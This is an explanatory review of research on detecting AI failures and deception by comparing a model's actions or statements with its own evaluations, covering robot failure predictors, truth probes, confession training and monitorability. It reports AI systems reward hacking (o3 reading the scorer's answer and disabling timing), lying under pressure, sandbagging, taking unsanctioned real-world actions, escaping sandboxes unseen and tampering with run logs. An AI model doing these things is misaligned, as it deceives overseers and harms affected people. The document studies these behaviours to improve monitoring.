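Most recent robotics studies test an alarm that goes off when the predicted chance of success is low, which isn't strictly evaluator-action disagreement. If the evaluator rates every available action poorly, the action regret can be zero even though the attempt is about to fail.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) tested such an alarm on vision-language-action models in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*. They added a small network that reads either the robot policy's action probabilities or internal activations, and trained it on attempts labelled as successes or failures. Training moves the network's prediction at each step towards its prediction at the next step, and its final prediction towards the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers proved that the predictor with the lowest expected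 squared error is the policy's value function.

The table gives the AUC on tasks that the added network hadn't seen in training:

| Policy and setting | Average entropy of the policy | Value from action probabilities | Value from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, real arm | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
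| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The policy's entropy was no better than guessing at flagging failures, partly because some choices don't matter. When a robot moves its arm with nothing in the gripper, for example, the policy may give similar probabilities to opening and closing the gripper, but either choice is fine. The same action probabilities became useful once the added network had learned from labelled outcomes.

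The researchers scored every attempt at a task only up to the length of the shortest attempt. In some tests, successful attempts end early while failed ones run until time is up, so a detector could otherwise score well just by counting steps.

The new method did not always score highest, as a version of an earlier detector, *SAFE* (2025), beat it on the real arm with OpenVLA, reaching 0.83. *SAFE* also uses the policy's activations, and in its own tests the policy's uncertainty about each output was likewise a poor signal of failure. Comparing several sampled actions worked better and sometimes gave the best results on new tasks, but it took too much computation for real robots.

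A detector may not need an evaluator. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts failure from the movements the policy outputs. Its AUC for early detection on new tasks was 9.0% higher than that of the comparison methods, including some that read internal features.

Entropy can still help when combined with another signal. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a rule that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its generated actions also vary a lot. This rule caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a rule that needed only one of these signs. The looser rule catches more failures, and sooner, so it may suit a robot that could injure someone.

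A value function may react too slowly to a sudden mistake. *ValueFormer* (2026) trains one network to estimate both a robot's progress and the probability that it has just failed. In a sandwich-making example, someone disturbed the robot and it skipped the lettuce. The failure probability rose to 1.00, but the progress value barely moved. This is only one demonstration, but it suggests that a smooth measure of progress is poor at detecting sudden failures on its own.

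#### Independent detectors

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) found that a safety critic predicted falls about as accurately as a separate fall predictor in most cases. When the researchers disturbed the robot on flat ground, the critic's accuracy was 61.6% and the predictor's was 62.0%. The paper reports that the critic gave earlier warnings, which leaves more time to prevent a fall.

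A detector can also monitor the environment for changes without using the value function. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained networks to predict how each action changes the state and to work backwards from the result. An unusual mismatch triggers an alarm. Across six simulated environments with added faults, the detector had an AUC of 0.958. When they set it to catch 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. At that setting, if one step in twenty were faulty, only about 28% of its alarms would be real. A simpler version that only predicts forwards did about as well overall, and the researchers recommend it.

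These AUCs aren't directly comparable with those for robot policies, because a broken sensor may be easier to detect than a clumsy grasp. The detector would also miss a bad decision in a normal environment. The attacks on KataGo, for example, led it to make bad decisions without changing how the game worked.

Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing detectors. Alarm scores tend to drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing the steps after a fault with earlier steps can make a detector look effective. When they labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect the nonexistent faults. Comparing each step with the same step of a matching fault-free run removes this effect. A test of a value-based alarm needs a similar control, because values also change as a task progresses.

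### How to respond to an alarm

Replacing the policy's action with the one the evaluator rates highest makes sense only if tests show that this improves results on similar decisions. In the hypothetical case, overriding the policy at every alarm would change 485 failures and 950 sound decisions. Even if this fixed all 485 failures, the system would do worse overall if it also turned more than 51% of those sound decisions into failures. Overriding is safer when the gap in ratings is large and the policy itself proposed the alternative, as in the robot systems that re-rank proposals.

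More search is worth trying when the system can simulate the results of its actions with little compute, especially if the search can reach positions where the rules determine the outcome. But more search doesn't always improve accuracy. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo with an exact solver on 22 difficult Go endgames. Searching 100 positions per move raised the share of correct moves from 58.2% to 73.6%. Somewhat larger searches improved accuracy further, but it declined as the search grew beyond that.

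In a modified version of one endgame, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It rated the losing moves highly throughout, so its ratings didn't distinguish them from the winning moves. If the preferred move keeps changing as the search grows, there is no particular reason to trust the last choice over the earlier ones.

A system can save computation by searching only in doubtful cases. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' method skips search when the predicted chance of success is high. Otherwise, it samples several actions, simulates one step ahead, and takes the action with the best predicted result. In simulation, search guided by these predictions raised OpenVLA's success rate by 15%.

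A person can help when every option looks poor or the robot has stopped making progress. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when eight people chose to take over from a simulated robot, and rated the robot's actions with a separately trained value function. Action regret, the difference in value between the best available action and the robot's action, was about the same whether or not the person stepped in, so it didn't explain the interventions. People usually stepped in after the value had stopped rising or had fallen over several steps. Their interventions show when people think help is needed, which isn't always when it would improve the result. Their corrections were often worse than a trained robot policy's actions.

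Asking for help too often is also a problem. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to request help by rewarding timely interventions that improve its performance and penalising unnecessary alerts. For decisions that could cause serious or permanent harm, it may be worth accepting many false alarms and having the robot wait for an answer.

A person who reviews only the alarms will never see the errors that the policy and the evaluator share. KataGo's value head was over 99% confident during the ring attacks, so its ratings would not have prompted a request for help, although even an amateur could have spotted the danger. Some decisions without an alarm therefore need review too. In the hypothetical case, a random sample of 100 such decisions has only about a 16% chance of including at least one of the 15 missed failures. If the alarm missed half of all failures,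 that chance would rise to about 94%.

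## Can disagreement reveal deception?

Researchers can detect some deception by comparing a model's statement with its internal estimate of whether the statement is true. A contradiction between the two doesn't prove that the model meant to mislead anyone, because ordinary mistakes also cause contradictions.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. Deception is broader, because a model can also mislead people by leaving things out.

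The argument for using disagreement to detect deception has four premises:

1. The model has an internal evaluator that tracks the truth, or what the user wants.
2. The deceptive act gets a low score from that evaluator.
3. Researchers can read the score without the model's cooperation.
4. An honest mistake produces a different pattern.

Probes can separate right answers from wrong ones, which is fairly good evidence that language models have some information about truth, at least on the kinds of task the probes were trained on. It's less clear that a model's own evaluation would give a deceptive act a low score. The easiest way to get that score is to ask the model, but a deceptive model could lie in its reply.

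### Three cases that can look alike

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a program. The agent tampers with the timer instead, and the program appears to run faster. At least three kinds of failure could lead to this result, and in each one a different reading would contradict the agent's behaviour.

| Case | What the agent's own value estimate favours | What might contradict the behaviour |
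|---|---|---|
| Misgeneralised goal | Usually the action taken | The critic, if it learned a different goal from the actor |
| Reward hacking | The hack, because it earns a high score | The agent's judgement of what the user wanted |
| Deception for the agent's own ends | The deceptive act | The agent's information about what is true, which conflicts with its report |

An agent with a misgeneralised goal may act against its critic's evaluation without deceiving anyone. The CoinRun agent did this when it ran through a wall to which its critic assigned high value. The agent had no way to make a false statement, so it would have been wrong to treat the disagreement as a sign of deception.

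A reward-hacking agent can choose an action that it expects to earn a high reward but judges to be contrary to what the user wanted. The action conflicts with one of the agent's own evaluations, but the agent may be open about what it did.

An agent that deceives for its own ends is the hardest case. Suppose its goal is to stay in use, and it has just failed a safety check. It rates reporting the failure at 0.2 and hiding it at 0.9, so it reports "I passed." The action regret is zero because the action matches the agent's own ratings, so a monitor has to compare the report with the output of a truth probe to catch the deception. The probe might give the report only a 3% chance of being true.

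Ren and colleagues found some evidence that lying can fit a model's own preferences. They used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities to models' choices between outcomes, including 20 honest or dishonest acts such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models that valued the honest acts more, on average, relative to the dishonest ones tended to lie less in a separate test. The correlation was −0.52 over all the test examples, and stronger when the researchers left out examples where a model had no consistent belief. This correlation across models doesn't show that the utilities caused the lies. But a model that gives honesty little weight is unlikely to rate an action much lower for being dishonest.

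### Hacks that a model disowns

The best-known evidence that models can recognise their own reward hacking comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In one of METR's tasks, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step the system needed to time the program correctly.

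METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted, so asking the same question would not have revealed those hacks.

All ten answers concern one plan. They show that o3 judged that plan consistently, but not what share of hacks the question would detect or how often o3 would disown honest work. METR also asked only after o3 had written the plan, so the answers don't show that this judgement was available to o3 when it chose the plan.

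METR gave o3 one task with different instructions added to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, and METR notes that o3 could probably tell that the scenario was contrived. Still, o3 not knowing what the user wanted doesn't explain these results well.

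How often o3 hacked depended heavily on the task. METR found hacks in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, and in every run of one task from another set. In the second set, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which may have made it easier to exploit.

These hacks weren't good examples of deception. The comments in o3's code described the shortcut openly, and METR found that the agents were generally transparent about their methods. The case supports the claim that a model can choose an action it judges to be a poor match for the user's intent, but o3 wasn't hiding that judgement.

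A more serious contradiction appeared in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity test that asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

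Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

In its written reasoning during the runs, the model frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. This reasoning supported the attack, so a monitor that checked only whether the reasoning matched the action could have found no conflict. The conflict appeared when the researchers asked a separate question.

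The model's intent is still unclear. It may have produced an excuse for an attack it was already going to make, or it may have been bad at telling a simulation from the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

### Statements that contradict beliefs

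To separate lies from honest mistakes, researchers need to know what a model believes as well as what is true. MASK measures both. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a fact that people can verify, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement.
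2. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares them.

For the poverty example, the possible results are:

| Answer without pressure | Statement under pressure | Result |
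|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie, although the statement is true |

The second row matters most for detecting deception. The model is wrong about the poverty rate, but its statement matches its belief, so the test doesn't count it as a lie.

Among ten leading models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe current ones. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so it includes evasive answers as well as honest ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of examples.

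Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring rule may explain part of the decline in honesty. By its definition, a model without a consistent belief can't lie, and larger models gave consistent answers more often, so more of their responses could count as lies.

Two checks suggest that the labels are reasonably accurate. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o about its earlier responses, using prompts meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

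MASK provides good evidence that a model can state one thing under pressure and another without it. It provides weaker evidence that the model intends to mislead, because the researchers built that intent into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. A model that writes a false press statement may be following its instructions, with no goal of its own. The contradiction matters either way, because the statement could still mislead the public.

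The method also depends on the model reporting its belief truthfully when asked. A model with a strong reason to hide a fact might give the same false answer in both settings, and MASK would then record the lie as an honest mistake.

### Training models to confess

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to make models more cooperative by training them to report their own misbehaviour. After the model answers, it receives a second prompt to write a "confession", which lists what a good answer should have done, whether the model did it, and any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession for honesty alone. A model that cheated keeps any reward from the task and can earn another for admitting it.

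A model could try to fool this judge too. The researchers argue that honesty will usually earn more reward because a true confession is easy to write and check. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests with a hack. Hacking earns more reward on average. In the confession, falsely denying the hack might also fool the judge half the time. But if the judge can verify an honest admission 90% of the time, admitting the hack earns more reward than denying it.

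One test of this argument used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write responses whose sentences had particular numbers of words, and the same judge graded both the responses and the confessions. The model learned to fool it by putting labels such as "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting sentences of the wrong length, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence for the argument on tasks where the judge can easily check an admission, but weaker evidence about plans that leave no simple trace.

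Barak and colleagues also looked at kinds of bad behaviour that the confession training hadn't covered. After training, the model was more likely to say plainly that it had broken an objective, rather than express uncertainty as it often had before. Its confessions changed little in cases without bad behaviour, which it had already mostly reported correctly.

Confessions also help separate deliberate misbehaviour from honest mistakes, at least in these tests. The model was more likely to leave a failure out of its confession when it was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. That makes sense, because a confused model may have no correct judgement to report. So a confession that reports no failure isn't evidence that the answer is correct.

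Researchers can't assume the same pattern for a model that deceives for its own ends. If its goal depends on keeping a plan secret, confessing would work against that goal. Training can make a model habitually honest, but the habit may not extend to situations where it was never rewarded for confessing. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem the researchers didn't think to ask about.

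### Reading deception from activations

A probe could work without the model's cooperation, because it reads the model's activations regardless of what the model writes. A truth probe estimates whether a statement is true, so researchers can compare the estimate with what the model asserted. A deception probe is meant to detect deception directly.

A truth probe can give a low score to a statement that deceives nobody. For example, a novelist might ask a model to write dialogue for a dishonest banker. A probe might correctly mark the banker's lines as false, but the novelist asked for them. A deception probe is supposed to distinguish these lines from a lie to the user.

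One way to look for such a signal is to run the same input with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest, then subtract the activations:

v = activations with the honest instruction − activations with the dishonest instruction

Ren and colleagues used differences of this kind to change models' behaviour. They trained small additions to two older Llama models that pushed the models' activations towards the honest side. This raised honesty scores by 6.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Adding an instruction to be honest raised them by 12.2% and 8.8% respectively. The activations therefore contain something that affects how often these models lie, but changing it worked better than the instruction only in the larger model.

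A simple deception probe could measure how far new activations lie along the direction that separates instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty. But the probe might be detecting the instruction, a change of tone, or the effort of playing a role. A model that lies for its own ends has no such instruction. To train a probe on that kind of lie, researchers would need confirmed examples, and if they could confirm them easily, they would have less need for a probe.

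A high AUC on instructed lies versus ordinary conversation would show only that the probe separates those two groups. A convincing test would therefore have to include lies that nobody asked for, honest mistakes, fiction, and accurate quotations of false claims.

Anthropic already uses internal readings in its safety tests, though for a different purpose. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company measures whether a model treats a situation as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires a link between the internal reading and a particular choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

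A deception probe needs a similar link to the model's decisions, but even that link may not be enough. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether this awareness makes the model look safer or less safe.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also deceive evaluators by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might hide a dangerous ability so that its developer will release the model. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a UK AISI report, models can sometimes sandbag when a prompt tells them to, but the report found no evidence of models trying to do it spontaneously.

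Comparing generator and verifier seems well suited to detecting sandbagging. If a model gives wrong answers but a probe on its activations ranks the right ones highest, the model may be holding back. But honest models show a similar gap, as GPT 5.4 did with old basketball scores, so researchers would need to know how large the gap normally is for that model and kind of question. If they ask the model to verify answers instead of using a probe, it can sandbag the verification too.

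A very low score can be evidence of deception even without an internal evaluator. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses randomly will get about 25 right. The chance of it getting five or fewer is below one in a million, so a score that low suggests that the model is identifying the right answers and avoiding them, though a faulty answer key could have the same effect. Careful sandbagging is harder to detect this way, because if a model can answer 90 questions but deliberately gets only 45 right, the result looks like ordinary partial knowledge.

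OpenAI's confession research included a test in which a notice stated that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Unlike most of the tests, this one showed an apparent decline in full confessions after training. Barak and colleagues read the responses and found that most of the failures were borderline. The model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the limit, which is the motive that distinguishes sandbagging from a mistake.

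Researchers have tried many other approaches. In December 2025, UK AISI tested ten detection methods in an auditing game, where one team prepares models that may be hiding something and another tries to work out which ones are.

### Written reasoning is becoming less dependable

A model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) has been one of the easiest places to find a judgement that contradicts its actions. In 2025, METR built a classifier to look for reward hacking in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR reviewed the 15 highest-scoring cases and confirmed that the classifier had found reasoning about hacks.

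By December 2026 this kind of evidence had weakened. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are declining. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are declining faster than they had expected.

Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites an institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved problems that would take the same student at most about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could also judge, without writing it down, that the user wouldn't want an action.

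Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

Other tests of GPT-6 Astra had similar results. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. It reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when instructed to. It found no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore behave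 better overall while its remaining misbehaviour becomes harder to find.

Monitors that look only at actions don't fully make up for this. UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of Mythos 5.2's total. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

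Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current systems seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of traces in reasoning and logs. He still recommends treating everything a model writes as untrusted and protecting the systems that record it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs, although their reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

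### When a contradiction justifies an investigation

The best reply to these objections is that an alarm doesn't have to prove deception. It only has to find cases that are worth a closer look. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, with these contradictions between its statements and a truth probe:

| Type of answer | Number | With a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 10 | 8 |
| Honest mistake | 490 | 98 |
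| Correct and honest | 9,500 | 95 |

In this invented example, only 8 of the 201 contradictions (4%) involve deception, so punishing the model for every contradiction would mostly punish honest answers. But a reviewer who checks all 201 will see eight of the ten deceptive answers, while a random sample of the same size would include at least one only about a fifth of the time. The method is useful only if deceptive answers produce contradictions more often than honest ones do.

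An investigator can then test for intent by changing what the model stands to gain. In the sandbagging example, the researchers could give the same questions with a notice that the model will be deployed only if it scores above 50%. A model that doesn't know the answers should score about the same under both notices. If the score jumps from 45% to 90%, the model could already answer the questions, and the notice affected its score. An investigator can test a suspicious statement the same way, by asking for the same fact when a false answer would bring the model no advantage.

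A result like that is much better evidence of deception than a low reading from a probe, because it connects the false answer to a motive. But it still depends on the model treating the incentive as real. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that recognises both notices as part of a test could keep its score at 45% under each, so the investigator would see no difference.

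## What happens when disagreement is used in training?

Developers can use disagreement to choose which cases to train on more, and this has helped a strong Go program. They can also train the policy and the evaluator to agree, or penalise whatever the evaluator flags. Both methods are riskier, because training can remove the disagreement by changing the evaluator while the bad action stays the same.

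### Extra training where search corrects the policy

The documentation for the Go program KataGo describes policy surprise weighting, a method first used in a training run that began in January 2020. The method compares the policy head's probabilities with the training target that search produces. Search uses the value head, so a large difference usually means that looking ahead changed which moves the program prefers.

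Without the method, each position that gets a full search goes into the training data once. With it, KataGo does the following for each game:

1. It calculates the KL divergence between the policy and the search target for every fully searched position.
2. It gives each of these positions a weight of 0.5, which uses up half of the total weight.
3. It divides the other half in proportion to the KL divergences.
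4. It writes each position into the data once for every whole unit of weight, and treats the remaining fraction as the probability of writing it once more.

For a made-up game with four such positions, the weights would be:

| Position | KL divergence | Weight | Copies in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | One, with a probability of 60% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | One, with a probability of 60% |
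| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | One, with a probability of 70% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | Two, and a third with a probability of 10% |

The training data now contains a larger share of surprising positions than the games did. KataGo could correct for this by giving each extra copy less weight, but it doesn't. The policy only has to suggest moves for search to examine, so slightly overrating a rare good move does little harm. The documentation calls the method one of the larger improvements over earlier runs but gives no figures. KataGo also gives a small extra weight to positions with a surprising value, which the documentation describes as much more experimental.

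A position gets extra weight only if search finds something that the policy missed. If search and the policy favour the same wrong move, the KL divergence is small and the weight falls towards 0.5, so the position gets less training than it would have without the method. The documentation shows positions where an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.11%, 0.03% or 0.008%, so low that search may never try it. KataGo mixes random noise into the policy at the start of a search to make such discoveries more likely. It puts half of this noise on moves whose probability is low but still well above that of most legal moves. The project hasn't confirmed the benefit in controlled runs.

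VISA-VIS, the method that Grupen and colleagues tested on small games, also gives extra training to contradictions.

### Two ways to reach agreement

Suppose a game program can play move A, which loses, or move B, which wins. Its evaluator rates B higher, but the policy chooses A. The developers penalise action regret during training, and the penalty could reach zero in two ways:

| | Move played | Rating of A | Rating of B | Action regret | Result |
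|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A | 20% | 80% | 60 points | Loss |
| Policy moves to the evaluator | B | 20% | 80% | 0 | Win |
| Evaluator moves to the policy | A | 90% | 80% | 0 | Loss |

If training changes the evaluator to match the policy, the program still loses, and a monitor that checks action regret no longer raises an alarm. The penalty is zero in this case, but it is also zero if the policy changes to match the evaluator and the program wins, so the penalty does not steer training toward the winning policy.

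We could tell them apart with a saved copy of the original evaluator, which would still rate A at 20%. This works only if the original evaluator was right. If A had been the winning move, the correct repair would have been to change the evaluator, because changing the policy would have turned a win into a loss.

### Training the verifier to follow the generator

RankAlign, the training method that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2025, deliberately moves the evaluator. It takes pairs of answers, often to different questions, where the generator gives one answer a clearly higher probability than the other. It then trains the verifier to give the more probable answer a higher probability of "Yes". The loss for each pair is:

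L = −log σ(β · [log P(Yes | more probable answer) − log P(Yes | less probable answer)])

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The researchers also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the verifier's ranking.

RankAlign raised the correlation between the generator's and verifier's log-odds by 0.318 on average, but accuracy didn't generally rise with it. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on naming categories and on choosing synonyms that fit a sentence. Generator accuracy is how often a right answer's first token is among the model's 100 most likely tokens, or a wrong answer's first token is not.

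| Task | Training | Correlation | Verifier AUC | Generator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | None | 0.76 | 0.970 | 83.7% |
| Categories | Verifier follows generator | 0.94 | 0.935 | 83.8% |
| Categories | Generator follows verifier | 0.87 | 0.956 | 90.2% |
| Synonyms | None | 0.58 | 0.861 | 77.7% |
| Synonyms | Verifier follows generator | 0.77 | 0.870 | 51.1% |
| Synonyms | Generator follows verifier | 0.47 | 0.724 | 79.3% |

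On categories, making the verifier follow the generator gave the highest correlation, but the verifier became slightly less accurate and the generator hardly changed. Making the generator follow the verifier raised the correlation less but improved the generator, possibly because the verifier was already very accurate on this task. On synonyms, making the verifier follow the generator reduced the generator's accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the loss covers only the verifier's replies. The generator and verifier use the same weights, so training one can damage the other.

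The worst side effect appeared on trivia. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation over correct answers rose from 0.19 to 0.65, but the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted fell from 64.3% to zero. This can happen because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two "Yes" probabilities. With β at 1, the loss is about 0.41 whether they are 80% and 40% or 0.8% and 0.4%, but the verifier rejects both answers in the second case. A new cut-off for acceptance might fix this, but the trivia test contained only correct answers, so it can't show whether the verifier still ranks them above wrong ones.

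High agreement can also hide the opposite failure, because a verifier that approves nearly everything will agree with the generator. Rodriguez and colleagues adapted the consistency fine-tuning of Li and colleagues and tested it on trivia with Gemma-2-2B. The verifier went from accepting 80.9% of the generator's own answers to accepting 99.9%, but the correlation over correct answers rose only from 0.19 to 0.20.

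### Tying refusals to the recognition of harm

A language model may register that a request is harmful and still comply. Chat models appear to have one direction in their activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work that distinguished these two directions. In the main models studied, the directions were similar in the middle layers and nearly unrelated in later ones.

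Some successful attacks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Others weakened the harm signal in the prompt, but it returned while the model was writing its harmful reply. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model knows what it is producing but fails to act on it. This conclusion may be too strong. They found the harm signal in the reply by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it could reflect the subject of the text rather than a judgement about it.

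Their method, HARC, trains the model to show both signals together. For a harmful request, the loss is:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse)

The two p values measure how closely the activations line up with each direction, and m is the minimum target for each. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_refuse is 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss penalises either signal if it is above zero. Similar terms apply to the start of the reply. The researchers also train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original behaviour on harmless ones.

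The researchers' labels determine which requests count as harmful, so the model can't reduce the loss by ceasing to recognize harm, as it could if the loss rewarded only agreement between its evaluation and its action.

The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The attack column averages results over four types of attack, and the last two columns come from two sets of harmless requests.

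| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
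| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

HARC made the models much harder to attack without making them refuse many more harmless requests, and their average scores on ability tests hardly changed. Refusal rates are essential for comparing methods, because another method cut successful attacks on Qwen to 1.9% but made the model refuse every harmless request in both sets. It's less clear how much of HARC's advantage comes from linking the two signals, because the ordinary fine-tuning it was compared with had no term to preserve behaviour on harmless requests.

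One type of attack still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama, down from 35.0%. It produced little of either signal at the prompt, so the training had almost nothing to strengthen. A monitor that compared the two signals would probably miss this attack too. Training also made the two directions more alike in the layers it targeted, so they should contradict each other less often there. This may make the remaining failures harder to detect by comparing the two directions.

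Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically against HARC, but they found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples.

### Penalising what a detector flags

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested using a monitor's score as a penalty. The model Qwen3-8B had up to three rounds to write a program that passed visible tests. It could cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program or, in one version of the task, by editing the tests.

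The prompts told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so the cheating rates don't apply to ordinary use. Under a neutral prompt that didn't allow the model to edit the tests, it took a shortcut in 0.9% of attempts, compared with about 22% under the original prompt.

The researchers collected 173,561 attempts. GPT-5.4 judged most of them, using the submitted files and the results of hidden tests, and the researchers counted an attempted shortcut as cheating even if it failed. This choice mattered because, in the version with editable tests, a probe trained only on successful cheating had an AUC of 0.149 for shortcut attempts in general. That means it usually rated honest work as more suspicious than cheating.

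The main comparison is between two kinds of probe. HackTrace reads the model's activations while it writes its program. For the self-report probe, the model receives the finished files, the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a prewritten answer, "Yes". The probe reads the activations at the end of that answer, which isn't a confession because the model didn't produce it. Both probes learned from the same labels of cheating and honest work.

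| Detector | AUC within each problem |
|---|---|
| Asking Qwen3-8B whether the files contain a shortcut | 0.785 |
| Features of the submitted files | 0.985 |
| HackTrace, activations only | 0.987 |
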